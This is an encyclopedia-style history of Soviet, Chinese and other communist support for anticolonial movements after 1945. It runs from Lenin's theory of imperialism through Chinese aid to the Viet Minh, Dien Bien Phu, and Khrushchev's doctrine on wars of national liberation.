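# Soviet and communist support for anticolonial movements after 1945

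## Why did communists oppose colonial rule?

After 1945 the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and the communist states of Eastern Europe gave diplomatic backing, money, arms and military training to peoples fighting European colonial rule, and later aided many of the states those peoples founded. Much of this help went to liberation movements, which are organisations that fight, by politics or arms, to end colonial or white-minority rule over their countries. An outside state that supplies a weaker party in this way is called its patron, and the weaker party is called the client. These terms do not imply that the client obeyed the patron.

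The communist doctrine against colonial rule predates the postwar aid to anticolonial movements. Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolsheviks to power in Russia in 1917, developed it between 1916 and 1920, when hardly anyone who ran a European empire expected to lose it.

### The empires and the order in which they ended

In 1945 Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Portugal and Spain still held colonies overseas. The United Nations counts 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, in dependent territories that year. *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) gives about 644 million for 1938, excluding Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, which already governed themselves under the British Crown. Britain ruled some 500 million of these people, most of them in India, and also held Malaya and large parts of Africa. France held Indochina and much of northern and western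 Africa. The Netherlands held what is now Indonesia, Belgium held the Congo, and Portugal held Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Spain held only remnants of its former empire.

Decolonization began in Asia. Britain left India and Pakistan in 1947 and Burma and Ceylon in 1948. Indonesian nationalists declared independence in 1945 and fought the Dutch until 1949, and France gave up Indochina in 1954 after an eight-year war. In North Africa, Morocco and Tunisia became independent in 1956, and Algeria in 1962 after its own eight-year war. South of the Sahara, Ghana became independent in 1957 and Guinea in 1958. Nigeria, the Belgian Congo and most of French Africa followed in 1960, and Kenya in 1963. Portugal, the oldest overseas empire, kept its colonies longest. Army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon in 1974, and by the end of 1975 Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Angola were independent.

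By 1975, only Hong Kong, Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), South West Africa (now Namibia) and some small territories remained under colonial rule. Jansen and Osterhammel record that the United Nations had 51 members at its founding and 144 thirty years later.

### Why colonies mattered to a theory of capitalism

In *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, Lenin argued that monopolies had replaced free competition in the rich countries. They accumulated more capital than they could profitably invest at home, because farming lagged and most people were poor. He thought capitalists would never use the surplus to raise living standards, since that would lower profits. They sent it abroad instead, to countries where capital was scarce, land and raw materials were cheap and wages were low. According to his figures, Britain, France and Germany had between 175 and 200 billion francs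 invested abroad by 1914. At a 5 per cent return, that brought in 8 to 10 billion francs a year.

Besides paying interest, a government that needed a loan might have to grant the lender a harbour contract or a tariff clause, or buy guns from the lender's own firms. Rival lenders competed for these favours, and owning a territory outright was the surest way to shut rivals out. In Lenin's account, the export of capital therefore led to the division of the world into colonies.

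Communists also argued that revolution in Europe depended on the colonies. Manabendra Nath Roy, a young Bengali revolutionary, made this case in 1920 at the Second Congress of the Comintern, the Moscow-led organisation of communist parties that existed from 1919 to 1943. According to the minutes, Roy argued that England's capitalist order would have collapsed long ago without colonial markets and raw materials. Extra profits from the colonies let employers grant concessions to the better-paid workers at home, the "labour aristocracy", who then saw no need for a revolution. Without the colonies, the concessions would stop. Karl Radek, a Comintern leader, gave a more practical reason. He argued that a revolutionary Britain could grow at best 30 per cent of its own food and might face an American blockade, so its survival would depend on whether the peasants of Ireland, India and Egypt regarded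 British workers as friends.

Lenin's own table of foreign investment around 1910 only partly supports his theory. Of 140 billion marks, 45 billion were in Europe, 51 billion in the Americas and 44 billion in Asia, Africa and Australia together. Less than a third of the exported capital had therefore gone to the continents where most colonies lay. Britain fits the theory best, with 29 of its 70 billion marks on those continents and additional investment in Canada. France had placed only 8 of its 35 billion there and had lent far more in Europe, chiefly to the Russian government. Lenin recognized this and called the French case "usury imperialism", but France still had the world's second-largest empire and had invested rather little in it.

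Western Europe had lost nearly all its colonies by 1975, but capitalism did not fall as communists had predicted. Jansen and Osterhammel find that the former colonial powers withstood the loss well, although France and Portugal went through political upheavals at home. Communists had a reply in *Draft Theses on National and Colonial Questions*, where Lenin (1920) warned that the imperialist powers would set up states that were independent in name but wholly dependent on them economically, financially and militarily. Later writers called this neo-colonialism, meaning control of a formally independent country through its economy, army or leaders. This reply saves the theory but limits its claim. If profits can keep flowing after independence, a colonial revolt hurts capitalism only when the new state also breaks its economic ties with the old ruler. A communist who believed this had reason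 to keep courting a country after it became independent.

Lenin was open about a second motive, which was to defend Soviet Russia. His draft theses described world politics as a struggle of the world's bourgeoisie, its property-owning class, against Soviet Russia, and called for the closest alliance of all colonial liberation movements with the Soviet state. He added that the interests of the struggle in any one country must give way to those of the struggle worldwide. In practice, Moscow judged what the worldwide struggle required. According to the minutes of the Communist International (Comintern), the Italian delegate Antonio Graziadei told the congress that nobody could separate the Comintern from the Soviet government, and that necessity might push the Russians, against their will, into opportunism.

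### Roy's objection

Most colonies had few factory workers and hardly any communists. The people opposing colonial rule were lawyers, teachers, merchants and landowners, many of whom wanted a capitalist country of their own. Communists had to decide whether to help them.

In his draft, Lenin argued that all communist parties must assist "bourgeois-democratic" liberation movements, by which he meant movements for national independence and political reform that would leave private property in place. The Comintern should enter a "temporary alliance" with these movements but never merge with them. It must keep even the smallest communist group independent, because communists would one day have to fight their present allies.

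Roy thought such allies would desert. The Daily Star's *The Roy-Lenin debate on colonial policy*, a reprint of a 1963 article by the political scientist John Haithcox, traces the quarrel to differing views of India. Lenin regarded Mohandas Gandhi, the leader of a mass movement against British rule, as a revolutionary. Roy considered Gandhi a religious revivalist and therefore bound to be a social reactionary, whatever he did in politics. Roy also expected Indian capitalists to use popular unrest to win concessions from Britain, then grow afraid of the unrest and settle for less than full independence. He wanted the Comintern to concentrate on building communist organisations of workers and peasants.

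Roy's case rested on a generous estimate of the workers' and peasants' strength. He told the congress that India had five million industrial workers and 37 million landless peasants, who would soon act independently. India had no communist party at the time, only scattered revolutionary groups. CPI(ML)'s *Comintern and the Colonial Question*, an Indian communist party's account that sides with Lenin, shows that the drafting commission toned down Roy's claim that organised socialist or communist parties, closely tied to the mass movement, already existed in most colonies. The commission's version referred instead to "revolutionary parties" that were trying to get close to the workers.

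Roy won a change of wording in return. Lenin told the congress that the commission had replaced "bourgeois-democratic" with "national-revolutionary" almost everywhere. He also conceded that any nationalist movement in a peasant country was bound to be bourgeois-democratic, so the new term covered the same kind of movement but set conditions for supporting it. Communists would support nationalists who were really revolutionary and who did not prevent them from organising the peasantry. The congress adopted both men's theses, and communists could later quote whichever suited them.

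Some delegates found even this too generous. Sultan-Zade, from Persia, wanted to support nationalists only where their movement was very young, because he thought that elsewhere such support would drive the masses "into the arms of the counter-revolution". Graziadei wanted to replace the duty of "support" with one of "active interest", a phrase an Irish delegate called meaningless.

The test was hard to apply because it depended on guessing what allies would do once they were winning. In China, the Comintern had its Chinese members work inside the Nationalist party, but in 1927 the Nationalist general Chiang Kai-shek turned on them and had thousands killed. Roy, who was in China as the Comintern's representative when the alliance broke down, lost his influence in Moscow and was expelled in 1929. In India, the Congress party of Gandhi and Jawaharlal Nehru did not settle for less than independence.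 Roy's suspicion of nationalist allies was right about China but wrong about India, and a communist official in 1920 could not have predicted this from the theses.

Communist states faced this question again whenever they had to choose which movements and governments to support. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader from the mid-1950s, extended Lenin's position to include support for governments that jailed their own communists, while Chinese communists treated armed peasant revolt as central. Both could cite another passage in Lenin's 1920 report, in which he said that poor countries might, with Soviet help, reach communism without going through capitalism.

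### The Comintern's colonial work

As Djagalov (2020) points out in *The Communist University for Toilers of the East (KUTV)*, the Soviet Union was for a long time the only state to put significant resources into anticolonial struggles. The university, in Moscow, taught more than a thousand students at a time between 1921 and 1938, some from Soviet Asia and some from abroad. Its foreign section trained over a dozen future leaders of communist parties, as well as Ho Chi Minh, who later led Vietnam's war against France. Communist support also gave activists useful contacts. In 1927, the German communist Willi Münzenberg arranged a congress in Brussels, with the Comintern's approval, that founded the League Against Imperialism. In *The League Against Imperialism*, Louro, Stolte and colleagues (2025) count 174 delegates from 134 organisations. Nehru was active in the League's early years. In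 *Willi Münzenberg, the League Against imperialism, and the Comintern* (Nadi, 2017), the historian Fredrik Petersson explains that Moscow took every important decision on the League's budget and staff, and feared that it might become an International in its own right. The congress's organisers had also promised Belgium's foreign minister that nobody would criticise Belgian rule in the Congo.

Graziadei's worry proved justified in the 1930s. Joseph Stalin, by then in sole control of the Soviet Union, wanted Britain and France, the two largest colonial powers, as partners against Nazi Germany, so the Comintern scaled back its anticolonial work. George Padmore, a Black activist who had edited its paper *The Negro Worker*, broke with the Comintern over this and over Moscow's reluctance to help Ethiopia against the Italian invasion. The League dissolved in 1937. The school closed during Stalin's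 purges, in which, Djagalov writes, the police arrested a sizeable part of its teachers and Moscow-based graduates and executed some of them. The Soviet Union lost much of its knowledge of the colonial world and many of its contacts there. In 1943, with Britain and the United States as his wartime allies, Stalin dissolved the Comintern itself.

### Patrons, movements and two kinds of effect

After 1945 the Soviet Union was the largest patron. Communists took power in China in 1949, and China became a patron in its turn and then a competitor. Cuba joined after its revolution of 1959. Czechoslovakia and East Germany were the most active of the Eastern European states. These are the movements they dealt with most:

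| Territory | Ruler | Main movements | End of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | France | Viet Minh, led by Ho Chi Minh | 1954 |
| Algeria | France | National Liberation Front (FLN), which proclaimed a provisional government, the GPRA, in 1958 | 1962 |
| Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde | Portugal | African Party for the Independence of Guinea and Cape Verde (PAIGC) | 1974 and 1975 |
| Mozambique | Portugal | Mozambique Liberation Front (FRELIMO) | 1975 |
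| Angola | Portugal | Three rivals: the People's Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA), the National Liberation Front of Angola (FNLA) and the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA) | 1975 |
| Zimbabwe | White settlers | Two rivals: the Zimbabwe African People's Union (ZAPU) and the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU) | 1980 |
| Namibia | South Africa | South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO) | 1990 |
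| South Africa | White minority | African National Congress (ANC) | 1994 |

This table omits most of the colonies that became independent after 1945, because their rulers left without a long war. A patron may have mattered in those places too, though not through its weapons. A patron has a direct effect through what it delivers, such as weapons or cash. For example, mortars from abroad might force a Portuguese garrison to abandon a district. A patron can also have an indirect effect merely by being available, because the ruling power fears that its subjects will turn to it. Even if Moscow spent nothing, a British governor might hand power to an elected moderate five years early for fear that delay would favour the communists.

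Historians' explanations of decolonisation allow for both direct and indirect effects of communist support. Jansen and Osterhammel distinguish five explanations. Direct effects would fit the one that credits liberation movements with toppling colonial rule. Indirect effects fit those in which European governments calculated that a colony had become too costly or risky to keep, or adjusted to a world dominated by two superpowers. Indirect effects are also much harder to prove. Invoices record arms shipments, but the only evidence of officials' fears is in what they wrote to one another, and European states have lost, destroyed or kept closed many of their colonial files.

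Fear of Moscow could also hurt the colonised. Before about 1950 the United States still had some reputation as an anticolonial power. Once the Cold War had spread across the world, it was likely to oppose any movement that looked revolutionary, and a colonial government that could point to communists among its enemies had a reason to ask Washington for help in keeping control.

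## Why did colonial revolts get so little help from Stalin?

In 1945 the Soviet Union asked its wartime allies to let it administer Tripolitania, an Italian colony in what is now western Libya, on the coast facing Malta and Sicily. The British army had taken Italy's African possessions, and the victors planned to put such territories under trustees, states that would govern them under United Nations supervision until they were ready for independence. Moscow wanted to be Tripolitania's sole trustee.

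Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pressed the claim at a conference in London that September, while Stalin directed him by cable from a holiday on the Black Sea. In the cables, published in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov 1999), Stalin told Molotov that he could give up a naval base but must insist on keeping a limited number of warships in Tripolitanian ports. Molotov spoke only of merchant ships. He also cited the Soviet Union's war losses and its record with its own nationalities. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russia's Attitude Causing Concern*, Moscow believed that its experience of "developing backward peoples in Central Asia" qualified it for the job.

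The allies refused, and when Stalin raised the matter again with Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, on 24 December, he complained that Britain had India and the countries around it, America had China and Japan, and the Soviet Union had nothing. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of Comrade Stalin's Conversation with E. Bevin* (1945), he added that he did not want Britain to leave its colonies, since this would not serve "peace-loving, democratic countries". A week later Bevin reported on the Moscow talks to British ministers. The UK Cabinet's *Cabinet conclusions on Trusteeship of Tripolitania, the future of Indonesia* (1946) records Stalin as anxious for the British to stay in Egypt and hopeful that India would remain in the Commonwealth.

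Stalin was asking Bevin for a favour and had reason to flatter him. He also did not keep to these views. When Egypt later took its quarrel with Britain to the UN Security Council, Moscow backed Egypt. But the Tripolitania claim is hard to explain except as a bid for territory. Mazov's *The USSR and the Former Italian Colonies (1945-1950)* (2013), which draws on the Russian foreign ministry's archive, concludes that Soviet officials cared much more about the location of Libya, Somalia and Eritrea than about their prospects for revolution. They changed the official Soviet position four times. By 1946, according to State Department minutes, Molotov was proposing to return the colonies to Italy as trustee.

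Stalin also doubted that colonial revolts could lead to socialism. Gerasimov (2025), in *The Rise of Soviet Asian and African Studies*, explains that Stalin thought only the capitalist great powers mattered in world politics and only industrial Europe had workers organised enough for a revolution. Few people could have told him otherwise, since Soviet African studies consisted of a few anthropologists and linguists. Even in neighbouring China, Moscow recognised the Nationalist government after the war and, in Gerasimov's account, shifted its support to the communists only in 1948, when the Nationalists were plainly losing.

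### Two camps

By 1947 the wartime alliance had broken down over Europe. That September Stalin set up the Cominform, or Communist Information Bureau, a smaller successor to the Comintern with only European members. At its founding meeting Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest lieutenants, declared that the world had divided into an imperialist camp led by the United States and a democratic camp led by the Soviet Union.

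Zhdanov described Indonesia and Vietnam as associated with the Soviet camp and India as sympathetic to it. But his scheme had no place for a government that wanted to join neither camp, which was the policy of India's prime minister, Nehru. Soviet writers soon treated Indian independence as a deal between the British and the Indian rich, and after 1948 they also denounced Sukarno, the president of the Indonesian republic that was fighting the Dutch. Most colonies had nationalist leaders like these, so the doctrine ruled out most of the movements Moscow might have helped.

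It also changed Asian communists' strategy. They had mostly worked in a "united front" with nationalist parties, but now turned to a "united front from below", trying to win over the nationalists' followers while opposing their leaders. This was close to what Roy had proposed to the Comintern in 1920.

### Did Moscow order the risings of 1948?

In 1948 communists took up arms in India, Burma, Malaya, Indonesia and the Philippines. A year earlier most of their parties had been running trade unions and taking part in legal politics. Many Western observers suspected that Moscow had planned the revolts and passed on the plan in Calcutta. A Soviet-controlled youth federation had held a conference there in February 1948 for young people from all over Southeast Asia, and the Indian Communist Party had met there a few days later.

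The American political scientist Ruth McVey challenged this account in 1958. She argued that the two-camps doctrine had reached Asia before the conferences, and that the rebels had their own reasons and opportunities to revolt. She thought the doctrine may have contributed to the revolts but did not start them.

Efimova's *Did the Soviet Union instruct Southeast Asian communists to revolt?* (2009) uses the Soviet Central Committee's secret papers on the youth conference, which historians could consult only after the Soviet Union collapsed. She found no sign of a plan to call on Asian communists to revolt against their governments. Soviet officials wanted better information and contacts, and they were cautious about the local parties' prospects.

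Hack and Wade (2009), in *The origins of the Southeast Asian Cold War*, accept that Moscow almost certainly gave no orders, but they reverse McVey's image. They argue that the tinder was local and that Moscow "carelessly tossed the match down" with little idea of what would follow. Their best evidence is that several parties revolted at what looked like a bad time. India's communists faced a government that had just won independence. The Malayan party, whose members were mostly Chinese, knew that much of the Malay population distrusted it after racial violence in 1945 and 1946. As late as December 1947 it reaffirmed its policy of peaceful political and union work, but in March 1948 it decided to prepare for an armed revolt and used the language of the two camps to justify doing so in poor conditions.

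It is hard to judge how much foreign guidance contributed to the revolt in Malaya, because the party was also under heavy pressure from the British authorities and had just discovered that its former leader was a traitor. The link is clearer in Indonesia. Muso, a veteran communist who had spent years in exile, returned from Prague in August 1948 with new guidance that the Indonesian party had sought from Soviet and Dutch communists. On 18 September communists seized Madiun, which *Communism in the Republic of Indonesia* (1948) calls the third-largest city in the republic's part of Java. The republic's army crushed the uprising within weeks and killed Muso.

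In 1948 Indonesian communists attacked an anticolonial government in the middle of its war with the Dutch, and that government gained from defeating them. Mason calls the rising an important turning point in American policy, which had until then favoured the Dutch, in *The PKI-FDR Uprising of 1948 and US Policy Regarding the Dutch-Indonesian Dispute*. It strengthened the belief in Washington that fighting communism first required a fair settlement with Indonesian nationalism. The Netherlands gave up Indonesia at the end of 1949. Communism thus helped the nationalists indirectly, because fear of it benefited a government that had just shown it would use force against communists.

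In *USSR and revival of Indonesian Communist Party*, Efimova (2009) found that Stalin later played an active and personal part in rebuilding the Indonesian party's organisation and doctrine, between 1951 and 1953.

### The Viet Minh find a patron

Ho Chi Minh had better communist credentials than almost any other colonial leader. He declared Vietnam independent in September 1945 and was at war with France by the end of 1946, yet no foreign state recognised his government until 1950. Stalin cared more about France than about Vietnam. Communists sat in the French cabinet until May 1947, and Stalin hoped for French support over the future of Germany.

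The Viet Minh therefore fought with whatever weapons they could find. According to a US Army handbook quoted by Bruce, a writer on military small arms, they first used abandoned French, British, Japanese and American stocks and later captured more. France had over 90,000 fighters in Vietnam by March 1947. The Viet Minh survived for three years without a patron but could not drive the French out.

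In October 1949 the Chinese communists won their civil war, and by the end of the year their army had reached the Vietnamese border. China recognised Ho Chi Minh's government in January 1950, and the Soviet Union followed on 30 January. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *China Establishes Diplomatic Relations with the Democratic Republic of Vietnam* dates China's recognition to 17 January, though many histories give the 18th. When Ho travelled to Moscow soon afterwards to ask for help, Stalin told him, by Chinese accounts, that supplying the Viet Minh was mainly China's job. Stalin had already suggested to Chinese leaders in 1949 that they take the lead with revolutions in Asia. The arrangement required little Soviet aid and kept Soviet soldiers out of a war with a Western power. Some Soviet trucks and anti-aircraft guns later reached the Viet Minh through China.

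Communist recognition of Ho Chi Minh's government also helped bring in American support for France. Hack and Wade describe how the United States had doubted French policy in Vietnam and pressed European governments to concede more to nationalists. In February 1950 it recognised the rival government that France had set up under the former emperor, Bao Dai, and by March it was ready to support the French war effort. By 1954 it was paying for most of the war.

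*Aid, Chinese Communist*, an entry in UQAM's historical dictionary of the Indochina War, uses Vietnamese sources to put Chinese aid between May 1950 and June 1954 at about 21,500 tons, including rice, trucks and medicine as well as weapons.

| Period | Tons | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 1950 | 3,983 | 498 |
| 1951 | 6,086 | 507 |
| 1952 | 2,160 | 180 |
| 1953 | 4,400 | 367 |
| January–June 1954 | 4,892 | 815 |

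The CIA's *Chinese Communist Military Aid to Viet Minh Troops* (1950) reports that the Chinese Communists supplied 570 tons of rifles, machine guns, artillery, bazookas and other equipment between 1 July and 10 August 1950. That is 14 tons a day, close to the 16 in the Vietnamese figures for that year. Most of it came by land, but motor junks also carried supplies to the island of Hainan, and smugglers took them on to the central Vietnamese coast.

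Fourteen tons would fill about six small army lorries, which is not much for a war, but the Viet Minh found most of their own food and labour and could devote much of their imports to goods they could not make. They also paid for some of these imports. According to the CIA's *Acquisition of War Materiel by the Democratic Republic of Vietnam*, the Viet Minh ordered soldiers and civilians to carry about 30 kilograms of grain each to Cao Bang, near the border, and the soldiers brought Chinese munitions back.

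Tonnage figures leave out China's advisers and the use of its territory. In 1950, a Chinese military mission under General Wei Guoqing joined the Viet Minh, with some 280 people according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Vietnamese units trained and collected their equipment at camps in southern China, which France could not attack without risking war with China. That autumn, these better-armed troops drove the French from their main border posts, which opened the supply roads.

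### What won at Dien Bien Phu?

In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near Laos. They hoped the Viet Minh would wear themselves out attacking a fortified base far from their supplies, as they had at Na San a year before. The Viet Minh instead brought heavy artillery into the hills, opened fire in March 1954 and took the base on 7 May.

The UQAM dictionary credits Chinese aid "in large part" for the modern army that General Vo Nguyen Giap used there. Other explanations start with French mistakes. Military Wiki cites a shortage of concrete, tanks and air cover, and Plating's *Failure in the Margins* studies the breakdown of air supply. These explanations are compatible, because Chinese aid partly caused the French supply problem. Artillery closed the airstrip, so all supplies had to come by parachute, and anti-aircraft guns forced pilots to drop them from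 higher up, which made more of them miss. The Viet Minh could not have bought or captured enough heavy guns and shells for this on their own.

But tens of thousands of Vietnamese porters and soldiers, not the Chinese, dragged the guns up the hills and kept the siege supplied for eight weeks. Vietnamese and Chinese accounts differ on who deserves credit for the campaign's most important decision, which was to call off a hasty assault in January and prepare a slower one. Giap wrote that he made the decision against the Chinese mission's earlier advice, while Chinese accounts give the mission part of the credit.

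Chinese aid was probably necessary for the siege, but less clearly so for France's departure. The war was already so unpopular in France that the government would not send conscripts. Even without Chinese guns, a guerrilla war might have exhausted French patience some years later.

### Partition at Geneva

The day after Dien Bien Phu fell, a conference in Geneva took up the future of Indochina. The Viet Minh had won the decisive battle and held much of Vietnam, but China and the Soviet Union pressed them to settle for half the country. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, negotiated the first draft of the agreement with the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France. According to *People's Republic of China in Vietnam* (2010), Zhou feared American intervention and urged the Viet Minh to accept a partition at the 17th parallel. China had just fought the United States in Korea for three years, and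 a divided Vietnam was also less of a threat to China than a united one.

Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors wanted calmer relations with the West. They also hoped that France would reject a planned West European army that would include Germans. Molotov, one of the two chairmen of the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina, helped broker the final terms. The Viet Minh had asked for a dividing line much further south. They got the 17th parallel and a promise of elections in 1956 to reunite the country, but the elections never took place.

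In 1979, after Vietnam and China had gone to war, Hanoi accused China of having betrayed the Viet Minh in 1954 by pressing them to stop fighting and accept a compromise. But in 1954 Ho also worried about American intervention, and he defended a compromise to his own party. The Viet Minh gained undisputed control of a state in the north, which they had not had before China began to help them. Still, they could not easily have refused, because their supplies for any further campaign came through China.

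### Malaya, where no patron came

When Malaya's communists began their war in June 1948, neither they nor the Viet Minh had a foreign patron, and the Malayans never gained one. Malaya's only land border was with Thailand, whose anticommunist government worked with the British, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea. Gerasimov writes that the Kremlin "shrugged off" the war. The insurgents, about 8,000 at their peak, relied largely on weapons left over from the war against Japan, some of which Britain had supplied. By the mid-1950s they had no chance of winning.

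The wars in Vietnam and Malaya differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much a foreign patron mattered. The Viet Minh could claim to speak for the Vietnamese as a whole and had run a government since 1945. The Malayan insurgents drew nearly all their support from the country's ethnic Chinese, who made up less than half the population. This made it easier for Britain to cut the insurgents off from their supporters. It moved some 500,000 people, mostly Chinese villagers, into guarded settlements so that they could not pass food to the fighters.

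Britain was also willing to leave. France fought on for years without offering the Vietnamese real independence, whereas Britain promised it to Malaya's anticommunist politicians and granted it in 1957, three years before the fighting officially ended. After that the communists could no longer claim to be fighting a colonial government for independence. Several hundred of them withdrew across the Thai border. This gave them the refuge they had lacked, but they had already lost the villagers who used to feed them. They held out there until 1989.

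## Why did Khrushchev turn to the colonial world, and how far would he go?

Stalin's successors looked first to Asia. In late 1953 and 1954 they offered trade and economic aid to Asian governments but, according to a CIA study, paid little attention to Africa outside the Arab countries. The larger change came in 1955, when Nikita Khrushchev, the party's first secretary, was gaining power over his rivals. Late that year he toured India, Burma and Afghanistan, none of which was communist or had joined a Western alliance. Zhdanov's doctrine of two camps had left no place for such governments, but Khrushchev treated them as partners. According to *Cold War Liberation* (Telepneva 2021), he argued that nuclear weapons had made a war with the West inconceivable and that the two systems should compete peacefully, above all in the former colonies.

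Neutral countries had also become more useful to Moscow. The United States and Britain were building alliances along the southern edge of the communist world, through SEATO in South-East Asia and the Baghdad Pact in the Middle East. Any country that refused to join was a gain for the Soviet Union, whatever its rulers thought of communism. Khrushchev's *Report of the Central Committee to the 20th Congress* (1956) counts neutral and socialist states together as a "Zone of Peace" of nearly 1,500 million people, more than half of humanity.

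Khrushchev told the delegates that new states no longer had to beg their former rulers for modern equipment, because socialist countries would supply it without political or military obligations. Czechoslovakia had just sold arms to Egypt. He added that the imperialists now had to make concessions to poor countries. He was describing an indirect effect, which could help even countries that never took Soviet aid.

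Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev acted from calculation or conviction. Telepneva thinks he acted from both. He wanted to purge socialism of Stalin's legacy and return to what he imagined Lenin had stood for, and Lenin's revolution still seemed to be under way in the colonies. His son Sergei recalled that there "the almost forgotten dream of revolution was reborn". But calculation alone could also explain the policy, since it won the Soviet Union friends and weakened the West without a war.

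### A shortage of people who knew Africa

At the 1956 congress Anastas Mikoyan, another Soviet leader, complained that the East had awakened but the Institute of Oriental Studies was still asleep. Its scholars worked mainly on ancient history, nomads and the Soviet Union's own Asian republics. Gerasimov describes how the institute's new director, Bobojan Gafurov, hired intellectuals close to dissidence alongside former security officers who had worked abroad. Moscow State University opened a department of Asian languages in 1956, but an Institute of Africa did not open until 1959.

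Some of the few available experts had been persecuted under Stalin. Ivan Potekhin, the Africa institute's first director, had studied Africa at the Comintern's university in Moscow until 1936, when it expelled him for supposed Trotskyism. Rostislav Ulianovskii had spent almost twenty years in and out of labour camps before his rehabilitation. In 1961 he became deputy head for Asia and Africa in the International Department, the party Central Committee's office for foreign parties and liberation movements. Younger officials often learned on the job. Petr Evsiukov became the department's desk officer for the Portuguese colonies because he spoke Portuguese rather than for any expertise on Africa. Visitors from the colonies usually first met the Solidarity Committee, a semi-official body founded in 1956 to deal publicly with African and Asian movements.

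Africans had asked for more than the Soviet Union was ready to give. In 1951, for example, a Nigerian union tried unsuccessfully to get one of its organisers a place at Moscow University. According to *Creating a Socialist Intelligentsia* (Katsakioris 2017), the Communist Party decided in 1958 and 1959 to build ties with sub-Saharan Africa and offer scholarships there. The Peoples' Friendship University opened in Moscow in September 1960 with 652 students, 179 of them African.

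No communist station had aimed programmes specifically at Africa before April 1958, according to the United Kingdom Delegation's *Anti-Western Broadcasts to Africa (South of the Sahara)* (1961), a note to NATO. Radio Moscow introduced Swahili broadcasts in 1960 and was airing seven hours of them a week by January 1961.

Soviet officials knew that their propaganda in the East was poor. In a secret memorandum, *Regarding Soviet Propaganda in the East*, Zhukov (1958) called the Soviet Union's Asian republics its best advertisement and complained that propagandists hardly used them. Molotov had cited the same republics in 1945 to support the Soviet claim to an Italian colony. Zhukov now wanted writers and historians from these republics to address people who had just gained independence from an empire.

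Teachers were even harder to find than broadcasters. In 1960 the newly independent Congo asked for 1,500 Soviet teachers and professors who knew French. Katsakioris finds that Moscow could hardly find a handful of professors who knew foreign languages well, and the 1,500 never came.

### The United Nations and the Congo

Sixteen African states joined the United Nations in 1960, and Khrushchev sailed to New York that September to court them in person. During the voyage he learned that he had lost an ally, the Congolese prime minister Patrice Lumumba. The Congo had become independent on 30 June, its army had mutinied within days, and Belgium had sent in paratroopers. When the mineral-rich province of Katanga seceded, Lumumba appealed for military help to the United States, the United Nations and the Soviet Union. In September the army's chief of staff, Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, removed Lumumba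 from power with American backing and gave Soviet and Czechoslovak diplomats 48 hours to leave.

Telepneva concludes that Moscow could not deliver military aid quickly over such a distance and would not risk a world war for Lumumba. Khrushchev blamed the Americans and the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, and spent the rest of the crossing planning reforms of Hammarskjöld's office. In 1961 Soviet and Czechoslovak intelligence services secretly supported Lumumba's followers in the east of the country, which was cheaper and less likely to start a wider war.

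In New York Khrushchev called for an immediate end to colonial rule everywhere. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had said that Britain did good in its colonies. In a reply reprinted in *The National Liberation Movement* (1963), a collection of his speeches, Khrushchev asked whether the reinforcements on their way to Rhodesia were doctors and teachers, and answered that they were troops and machine-guns.

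On 14 December the General Assembly adopted a declaration against colonialism, sponsored by 43 Asian and African governments, by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including the United States, Britain, France and Portugal. Khrushchev later called the declaration a victory and said it reflected the main point of the Soviet draft, although it was a different text. The declaration did not free any colony by itself, but the abstentions publicly aligned the United States with Portugal without the Soviet Union having to give anything up.

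### Which wars would Moscow support?

On 6 January 1961 Khrushchev spoke in Moscow to party officials and ideologists about a recent meeting of 81 communist parties. Chinese communists had accused him of timidity towards the West, so he had to show that avoiding a nuclear war did not mean giving up on revolution. He did it by sorting wars into kinds. The English text, *For New Victories for the World Communist Movement* (1963), lists three and puts liberation wars and popular uprisings together, but Khrushchev discussed the two separately, and American analysts counted four:

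| Kind of war | His example | His position |
|---|---|---|
| World war | The First and Second World Wars | Prevent it |
| Local war between states | The attack on Egypt in 1956 | Prevent it, because it may grow into a nuclear war |
| War of national liberation | Vietnam and Algeria | Support it |
| Popular uprising | Cuba | Support it |

Khrushchev's first argument against world war was the number of casualties. He cited American estimates that a nuclear war would kill or injure 50 to 75 million people in the United States within a day. He also thought communists did not need such a war. He predicted that Soviet industry would overtake American industry in total output by 1965 and in output per head around 1970, and that people everywhere would then choose socialism for themselves. He therefore saw the most important task as "to win time".

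Khrushchev could support liberation wars while calling for peaceful coexistence because he defined coexistence as a rule for relations between states. Communist and capitalist governments should not fight each other, but they would go on struggling by economic, political and ideological means. He saw a people's war against its colonial ruler as a claim to self-determination rather than a war between countries, so helping it did not break the rule. He thought such wars inevitable because colonial rulers "do not freely bestow independence". He said this in January 1961, although France had just let most of its African colonies go without a war.

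The weak point in Khrushchev's scheme is that he opposed local wars because they could spread, but colonial wars could spread too. France governed Algeria as part of its own territory, so anyone who armed the Algerian rebels was helping them fight a NATO member. Khrushchev did mention the danger of escalation in Vietnam, but only as something that had kept the Americans out.

Khrushchev was vague about what support would involve. The Algerians, he said, were getting help from neighbouring countries "and others sympathising with their love of freedom". He then promised that the Soviet Union would continue to help peoples fighting for their freedom, without mentioning weapons, money or soldiers.

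Within weeks, the CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Review*, which the State Department later published, pointed out that Khrushchev had evaded the question of whether the communist states would risk military clashes with the West. He had also carefully avoided saying which kind of war was going on in Laos, where Moscow and Washington were backing opposite sides. The review described his policy as one of limited risks for political gains. The vagueness probably suited him, because it let him sound militant to the Chinese without committing himself to a fight with the Americans.

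### Did fear of Moscow stop the West?

Khrushchev gave the existence of a socialist state much of the credit for decolonization. He called it a historical fact that every attempt to throw off colonial rule before the Russian revolution of 1917 had failed. This was wrong, since the United States had broken away from Britain in the eighteenth century, and most of Latin America from Spain and Portugal in the early nineteenth. His claims about Egypt and Indochina need closer examination.

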